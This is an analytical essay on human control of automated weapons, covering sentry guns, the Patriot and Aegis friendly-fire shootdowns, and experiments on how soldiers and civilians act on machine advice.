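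The surroundings matter too, because a burst that misses at sea usually lands in empty water. The land version of the Phalanx, the C-RAM, fires shells that self-destruct in flight so that live ammunition doesn't fall on the base it protects. The C-RAM can attack only projectiles in the air, whereas the naval gun can also attack fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason for this difference is the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. The two guns use the same cannon and radar, so a lack of technology is unlikely to explain the restriction.

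Crews can also limit how long the gun can act freely by switching to automatic mode when they expect an attack and switching back when friendly aircraft are nearby, which CNAS considers especially important for the larger air defences. This safeguard only works if somebody remembers to switch at the right moment, as the Stark showed. Supervised air defences have also shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner, so the sky around a ship or a missile battery is less simple than this argument implies.

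Finally, the person who would otherwise approve the shot is often on the ship or in the tank, and may die if the gun fires too late. This makes an automatic mode easier to accept than it would be for a weapon whose operator sits safely in another country.

Active protection systems are a useful check on these explanations because they meet some of the conditions better than others. Their targets are machines with distinctive signatures, and the crew's lives are at stake. Yet the United States, which pioneered the technology, had not fielded one by 2017, almost four decades after the first system entered service elsewhere. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the US military worried about the very short reaction time, enemy countermeasures and the danger to civilians and friendly troops, since many of these systems use explosive charges. The charges can harm people nearby, because infantry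 often walk beside tanks and tanks fight in towns.

The spread of anti-tank missiles to armed groups, along with concern about Russia, changed the calculation. Israel had used Trophy on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014 and reported far fewer armoured vehicles lost than in Lebanon in 2006, but the comparison is rough because the two wars differed in many other ways. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in 2014, though one campaign is a small sample. By 2017, the United States was hurrying to buy such systems because the danger to tank crews had grown, even though the danger to bystanders remained.

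### Two sentry guns

South Korea developed its sentry guns with the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) in mind, a strip about 4 kilometres wide along its border with North Korea. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) explains that the guns are attractive because the border is about 250 kilometres long, Seoul is only 35 miles to the south, and human sentries get tired, bored and frightened. The following details of the two guns come from his article, Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey and Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*.

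| | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Samsung Techwin | DODAAM |
| Development completed | 2006 | 2010 |
| Weapon | Light machine gun, range 800 m | Heavy machine gun; can also carry a grenade launcher or small anti-aircraft missiles |
| Detects a person at | About 3.2 km by day, 1.6 km at night | 3 km by day, 2.2 km at night |
| Other reported abilities | Gives spoken warnings, recognises raised arms as surrender | Gives spoken warnings, senses explosives under clothing |
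| Firing without approval | Disputed | Possible |

Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. Velez-Green thinks it probably could. Part of his evidence is a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that a human and not the robot should make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could decide. This evidence is weak, because an engineer whose gun could not fire without human approval could have said the same thing. He also cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, which confirms an autonomous function, and several news stories, which may not be independent of each other.

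Samsung denied that the gun could fire without human approval. The company told one magazine that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not automatically fire at what they detected. But Velez-Green points out that the gun had already brought South Korea bad publicity, so neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode if there was one. The conflicting accounts could be reconciled if the software could fire without approval but Samsung supplied the gun with that function disabled, though no public evidence settles the matter.

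The Super aEgis II's abilities are clearer. DODAAM originally designed it to do everything itself, from detecting a person to shooting. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. According to DODAAM, every user had chosen this mode. DODAAM had an interest in making that claim, and Boulanin and Verbruggen reported it in 2017, so it is weak evidence of what users do now. Army Guide's specification still lists autonomous firing "with Safety", and StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, reports that customers can have most of the safety features altered.

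Accounts of where the guns were used also conflict. Velez-Green cites reports that the South Korean army tested the SGR-A1 in the DMZ in 2010 and that several were in operation by 2015. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that neither gun has ever been in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. They report that the SGR-A1 was tested in Afghanistan and Iraq and retired by 2017, and that the Super aEgis II was exported to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to guard air bases and other sites.

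The armistice is a weak reason to rule out deployment. South Korean guard posts inside the zone have heavy machine guns anyway, as was clear in April 2025 when a soldier at one of them accidentally fired a round towards the North. StrategyPage says that South Korea bought most of the Super aEgis IIs for use on the DMZ. It also says that one failed to fire during an exchange of shots in May 2020, perhaps because its sensors found nobody to shoot at, but this account is doubtful. The Asia Business Daily reports that the military traced the fault to a broken firing pin in an ordinary K-6 machine gun with a remote firing system, which soldiers were trying to use on their commander's orders. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that a Super aEgis II was there.

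### Technology or the choice of target?

The Super aEgis II, built by DODAAM, could detect, track and shoot a person without help, but its users asked for a lock that kept a human in the loop. So a lack of basic technology cannot explain their choice.

Poor recognition is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sentry guns find people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The buyers reportedly objected to possible mistakes, not to automatic killing in principle, so better software might have satisfied them. DODAAM was working on an update to recognise uniforms, but a uniform would not show whether a North Korean soldier walking south was attacking or defecting.

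Velez-Green argues that the DMZ largely avoids this problem, because no civilians live there and most refugees leave North Korea by other routes. Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any person in the zone as an enemy. But StrategyPage says that most people who cross are North Koreans trying to escape. If so, the rule would misclassify most of the people who cross. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that some lawyers consider an automatic mode necessarily unlawful because the gun cannot identify civilians, while others think it could be lawful in a place like the DMZ, where civilians are unlikely to be present.

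The Phalanx can identify an incoming missile from little more than its speed and heading, but no measurement that easy distinguishes an attacker from a defector. Recognition is therefore harder when the targets are people, so "technology" and "choice of target" are not fully separate explanations.

A border guard also usually has more time. Someone running at 5 metres per second needs 160 seconds to cover 800 metres, the SGR-A1's range, so an operator could issue a warning and wait for a response. Velez-Green's best counterexamples are a sniper, who may shoot again or escape while the operator decides, and waves of attackers too numerous for a few operators to track. Both are good reasons to want an automatic mode in a war, but neither situation arises on most days at the border. In the May 2020 incident, the South Koreans fired their first aimed shot 32 minutes after hearing bullets hit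 their post.

They also had good reason to be slow. A mistaken shot on this border may be more dangerous than a late one, unlike on a ship, where waiting can be fatal. United Nations Command (2020), which oversees the armistice, found that both sides had violated it in that exchange. After the accidental shot in 2025, the South broadcast an explanation to the North, according to The Korea Times' *South Korean soldier accidentally fires machine gun at inter-Korean border* (2025). Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that a South Korean corps on the western border later changed its policy on keeping heavy machine guns loaded, apparently to prevent more accidents.

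The Bullfrog, a newer turret made by the American company Allen Control Systems, allows a closer comparison with the Super aEgis II because it can carry a heavy machine gun of the same 12.7-millimetre calibre, as well as other machine guns. It shoots at drones. Janes, a defence publisher, describes it as fully autonomous with a human on the loop. One version has an effective range of 800 metres. A small drone flying at 40 metres per second would cover that distance in 20 seconds, which is enough time for an operator to approve one shot, perhaps two, but not to deal with a swarm.

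Speed alone therefore does not explain why the Bullfrog's maker advertises supervision while the Super aEgis II's buyers insisted on approval. Buyers may accept automatic fire at machines more readily than at people, which would explain the difference. But the Bullfrog is also more than a decade newer, and its software may be better. The company says the US Army and Navy have already deployed it, according to Janes, but this does not show which mode their crews use.

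## The Patriot and Aegis shootdowns and what supervision asks of people

A sailor supervising a Phalanx may have only seconds to stop a mistaken shot. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew had about a minute to check a target and still shot down a British Tornado, killing both people on board. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that the operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of what went wrong in Iraq.

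### Three incidents in Iraq

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March while a nearby Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery electronically requested identification and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to shoot down such missiles in self-defence, so they fired. American investigators found no negligence, and the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that nobody had been disciplined.

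The British inquiry listed many contributing factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that software decided to fire.)

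The crew had a minute to decide, and the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had really been a missile.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, but nobody died. *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, recounts that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, gives neither the Patriot's classification of the F-16 nor the time the pilot had to decide. Although the Patriot did not fire, the lock-on shows how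 a system that alarms friendly pilots can endanger its own crew.

By the third incident, on 2 April, commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley writes that they wanted a second look at each target, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. A false ballistic missile track then appeared on the screens. Ding explains that Patriot radars could generate such tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

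The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its interceptor, which had its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He was on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

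According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley believes the crew that fired was shooting at the false track and may not have known it had engaged an aircraft. Either way, the three sites' agreement is weak evidence that their judgement was reasonable. If interference between radars caused the error, it probably misled all three sites, so they were not independently checking each other's work.

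An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor. Hawley thinks this relied on hindsight. He gives no figure for the time available, but says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get outside permission.

People played different roles in the two fatal cases. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The British account of the Tornado fits that description. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had tried to put a human back in the loop by keeping the launchers on standby, but an ambiguous order removed that safeguard.

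### One error in a million

Patriot crews also saw many friendly aircraft and correctly left them alone. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, and estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With that many, even a very reliable system is likely to make a mistake.

Suppose that each fire unit observed each flight once, which gives 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million observations. Suppose also that the software had a one-in-a-million chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft as a missile each time. The expected number of errors is 2.46. The probability of at least one is

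1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,460,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2.46) ≈ 91%.

To keep that probability below 5%, the error rate would have to be about one in 48 million.

This model is rough, because no unit saw every flight, but a unit might check the same aircraft many times. Errors also come in clusters, because an aircraft with broken identification equipment looks suspicious to every battery in range. Clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but makes a war with no errors more likely than the formula implies.

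The crew needs to know how likely an alarm is to be false, which depends on how many real missiles there are. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. The table is based on the same invented error rate and the assumption that the software detects every real missile.

| Real missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
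|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.46 | 21% |
| 90 | 2.46 | 3% |
| 900 | 2.46 | 0.3% |

The results in the war were close to those in the top row. Patriots engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. (Ding gives 25% because he includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot fired nothing.) The close match is partly luck, since nobody has measured the true error rate. But a crew could be wrong to trust the software's alarms even if the software almost never misclassified an aircraft.

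The odds of an alarm being real were probably worse for anti-radiation missiles, which is what the Patriot mistook the Tornado for. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with such a missile. If there were none, every one of these alarms was false. The British inquiry thought the software should have used much tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Army had prepared its crews for something closer to the bottom row. The Defense Science Board judged that a largely automatic system, with operators who trusted it, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a month in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they could recognise a false alarm.

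### What long watches do to attention and skill

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Even in wartime, a crew would rarely see the mistakes it was there to catch. Sixty fire units operating for 30 days make 1,800 unit-days, so two mistaken shootdowns amount to one per 900 unit-days. False tracks that nobody fired on may have been more common. Still, most operators could have served through the whole war and concluded from experience that double-checking the software was a waste of effort.

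Hawley describes several ways this work wears people down. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is tiring and stressful, and few people can do it well for long. Automation gives operators less to do but often more to watch, because complex systems have more parts whose status matters. A long run of successes encourages operators to skip checks. They also lose track of the wider situation, so they notice problems late and then need time to understand them before they can act. Over months, they lose the skills they would need to take over, which Hawley says also happens to airline pilots who rely too much on autopilots.

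This is why he thinks a supervisor may need more training than someone who operates a weapon manually. Manual operators practise their skills whenever they do the job. Supervisors need to understand both the air battle and the software, including how it classifies targets and when it fails, but an ordinary shift gives them no practice at either. They are most needed in unusual situations, which are also the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

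The Army was very pleased with the Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, but it then cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley writes that the training concentrated on getting crews certified, and the Army's own inquiry criticised its "rote drills". He concludes that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even though someone is sitting at the controls.

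Hawley was a participant, and in his account events proved him right. He had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He also had no comparison group of better-trained Patriot crews facing the same false alarms. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board criticised the same habit of trusting the system. Hawley writes that psychologists can foresee the kinds of mistakes operators will make, but not how many or when.

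### Did the designers set the crews up to fail?

Ding objects to explanations that begin with the crew. He argues that many accidents originate years earlier, when contractors design software with little input from its future users. By the time operators test the product, changing the basic design is too expensive. The Army Research Laboratory's study began as the "Patriot Vigilance Project", an investigation of whether operators were alert and disciplined enough, and ended with a warning against blaming them too much.

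The Patriot's automatic mode is good evidence for this view. An engineer told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack may accept almost any risk of error. The Patriot works in lower, busier airspace. Its operators also had few points at which they could influence a decision without switching the automatic mode off. The Army originally advised crews not to use the mode. Upgrades that began in 1988 let the Patriot attack ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to handle each step, and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

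In Ding's clearest example from that war, a Patriot at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because the software's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. More alert operators would not have solved that problem. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without a restart.

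*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, the advocacy group that proposed a five-second minimum for human decisions, argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. It says officials should therefore review them before awarding a contract. This probably overstates how fixed the conditions are, since the British inquiry blamed missing codes, poor communications and rules of engagement, all of which commanders could have changed in Kuwait without redesigning the weapon.

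### What changed after 2003

The most drastic change came immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile may land before permission arrives. No more missiles came, so the delay harmed no one. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

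The Army later added more oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Instructors began teaching incidents like those of 2003 and showing trainees how to question the software's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army came to accept that the system can be wrong. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and having Tornado cockpits warn the crew if it failed.

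But the Army did not make training much longer, and it kept moving operators to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley writes that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned to recognise the old accidents better than to handle new ones.

### What the Vincennes crew saw

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft appeared on its radar. About four minutes later, the crew decided to fire because they thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Two missiles brought down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, and killed all 290 people on board.

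The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, a system that connects a warship's radar, displays and missiles. People often describe the disaster as the opposite of the Patriot cases, because the crew was wrong when the machine was right. According to Ding's account, which draws on the Navy's official investigation, Aegis supplied accurate readings that showed the aircraft's altitude rising. The climb should have counted against the idea of an attacking fighter, but it didn't identify the aircraft as civilian. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a broader claim than Ding's account supports, that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off.

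The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out by comparing readings from different times, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pushed without success for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the technology, and recalls screaming at his boss about the indicator.

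Several crew members nonetheless reported that the airliner was descending. Ding discusses two possible explanations. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, because another American ship had entered a different number for the same aircraft. It then attached the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Or someone may have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for its altitude.

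The Navy and Congress put more weight on stress and expectation. Iraq had attacked the USS Stark only a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Investigators thought the crew had interpreted the evidence to fit the attack they expected. Later studies put more blame on information overload and awkward displays. Both explanations can be true, because people who expect an attack are less likely to recheck a number that seems to confirm it.

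The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the crew saw the climb and rejected it, they trusted Aegis too little. But if they read the wrong number, or the right number for the wrong aircraft, they may have trusted what they thought the system was showing them. In that case, teaching them to trust Aegis more would not have helped the passengers, but a clear indication that the aircraft was climbing might have saved them.

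### How the Army and Navy use similar systems

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis because both let crews choose among similar levels of automation. People can identify and engage targets themselves, software can identify targets for people to engage, or software can fire unless somebody stops it. The researchers argue that the Army and Navy taught their crews to use these options very differently.

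Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default and stressed how little time they would have to respond to a ballistic missile. The Navy usually has several qualified sailors work on identifying an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises crews to have as many aircraft as possible look at the unidentified one. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people, and that neither approach prevented a disaster.

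The comparison shows that a weapon's design does not determine how people use it, but it is much weaker evidence about which approach is safer. There are only a few accidents to compare, from different wars, and no count of how many friendly or civilian aircraft Aegis crews handled correctly. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons from that shootdown. It requires crews to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives, so in an emergency a Navy crew could treat a missing reply much as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado.

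### The Gettysburg, 2024

Something similar happened in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet it hit as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

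The ship's identification system was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had also failed repeatedly. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. It quotes the investigators, who described the crew's assumption that both systems worked as "expectation and false belief". The 1991 manual had warned Aegis crews about faulty identification equipment, but a general warning was not much help to sailors who didn't know their equipment was faulty that night.

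Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command. But the identification fault affected ships across the fleet. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and began 15 training initiatives. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group, but does not mention the software. Ding criticizes a similar omission in the Navy's report on the Vincennes, which refers to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA.

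Two later shootdowns have no published explanation yet. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people who suspect a Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a ground-based system was not at fault. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16, and an investigation is under way, according to the Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026).

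The Gettysburg investigation also recorded how long the crew took to react as the mistake became clear. The ship fired its two missiles within about a minute. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

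## How people act on machine advice in experiments and in war

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a false alarm, which looks like automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The Vincennes crew fired despite accurate readings from Aegis, which looks more like algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct. Accident reports can't show which mistake is more common, because nobody investigates when a crew rightly ignores a false alarm. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it.

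### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Each person did the following:

1. The participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail, then practised five times and got feedback after each attempt.
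2. In each of ten further rounds, the participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friend or enemy.
3. An adviser then gave its own answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. (In one condition out of nine, no advice arrived.)
4. The participant kept the original answer or changed it.

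The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. They mainly measured how often people changed their answers.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers after 20% of AI recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people who know it well rely on it about as much as they should.

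The switching rates alone don't establish this. Participants who already agreed with the adviser had no reason to switch, and advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however good those answers are. Switching rates could therefore range from zero, for someone who always ignored the adviser, to about 50%, for someone who always obeyed it. All three predicted rates fall in the lower half of that range. The best-informed people also switched less than the beginners, and if a rate of 20% shows aversion, it is hard to see why 16% shows good judgement.

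The direction of the changes is better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. So knowledge may have helped them decide when to take the advice. But few people scored near the top of the index. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

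Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. Participants deferred most when the adviser was described as a well-tested human, but they preferred a half-tested algorithm to a half-trained human.

Following the wrong advice may not have been a bias. Some participants heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, when it was no more accurate than a coin toss. The participants weren't much more accurate themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice. A person who is guessing and believes the adviser is competent has good reason to defer to it.

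### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that did find a difference. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

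The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public group. Both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labeled well tested as when it was labeled still in testing, while the label made almost no difference to the public group.

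These percentages are easy to misread because their denominators appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. The public group had 702 people, each with five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, so one would expect 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the study's count of 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, close to the study's count of 516. The table shows the effect of assuming that the advice was right in half of these rounds and wrong in the other half.

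| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | About 18% | About 8% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of rounds with right advice | About 90% | About 89% |

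Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the rounds with wrong advice. It predicts that the public follows such advice 18.2% of the time and cadets less than half as often, at 8.3%. These rates are close to those found by halving the denominators, and they are better to quote because they show how often people followed the machine's advice when it was wrong.

A more serious problem is that the aversion figures imply people rejected about 90% of correct advice, which is hard to believe. The study probably counts advice as followed only when someone switched to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but that would have left only about half as many rounds as they report.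 They caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, but including people who agreed with the machine would distort the results much more.

The true rate of aversion depends on how many first answers were wrong, which the published totals don't include. If, for illustration, people were as accurate as they had been in practice (52% for the public and 77% for cadets), the public would have started with the wrong answer in about 382 of the rounds with right advice and corrected it in about 78, refusing good advice in about 80% of those rounds. Cadets would have started wrong in about 59 rounds and corrected about 29, a refusal rate of roughly half. These estimates are fragile, especially for the cadets, because the numbers are small and the split between right and wrong advice may not have been exactly even. But they show that the two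 groups could differ a lot in aversion despite almost identical published rates. The study's conclusion that both groups are more prone to aversion than to bias is also unsafe.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more solid, though it is unclear how much West Point contributed to it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, by which time people had used AI tools more. The model adjusts for practice accuracy and background in AI, but it can't adjust for the year, because neither group was surveyed in both years. The cadets were also all at an American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets volunteered, and 236 of the 529 invited finished the survey. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference but don't claim to have proved it.

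Their experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on a machine's bad advice. The other kind is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The experiment couldn't measure this second kind because participants had no chance to reconsider their answers when no advice arrived.

### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of military officers, who are much closer to command than cadets are. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and professor at the Army War College, asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The versions varied at random in nine respects, including purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths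 and regulation. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters when the others vary too. Nearly 100 officers gave over 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, while those that shared control with a person averaged 0.68. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than the shared ones. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. Precision mattered about as much as autonomy. The most precise systems averaged 0.70 and the least precise averaged 0.59. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and systems that killed the most civilians averaged 0.47.

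On the original five-point scale, 0.59 is about 3.4 and 0.68 is about 3.7. Both are between neutral and mild trust, so these officers preferred some human control but did not reject full autonomy outright.

Lushenko defines trust as a belief that a technology will perform reliably, but the officers he surveyed may have understood it more broadly. An officer who rates a weapon lower for killing civilians may doubt that it works, or may think it works and disapprove of it. The survey also measured what officers said about hypothetical systems, not what they would do with a real recommendation. Officers who express only mild trust in AI could still approve nearly everything it recommends if checking takes effort.

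In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Kahn and colleagues, however, found that their West Point cadets were fairly cautious. The surveys asked different questions, but together they suggest that attitudes to AI vary within the military.

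### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to the decisions people make in war. The researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves approval to a person. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

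Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was larger when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have repeated their fears of rubber-stamping so often that they risk turning an untested assumption into conventional wisdom.

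This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer advice from a machine to advice from a person. They were averse to the algorithm in the strict sense only if it was at least as accurate as the human officers, because otherwise preferring the officers wasn't a mistake. A lower approval rate for the software's recommendations also doesn't mean that participants scrutinized them carefully. If they approved 95% of the strikes recommended by people and 85% of those recommended by software (invented figures), they would be less willing to follow the software but would still approve most of what it proposed.

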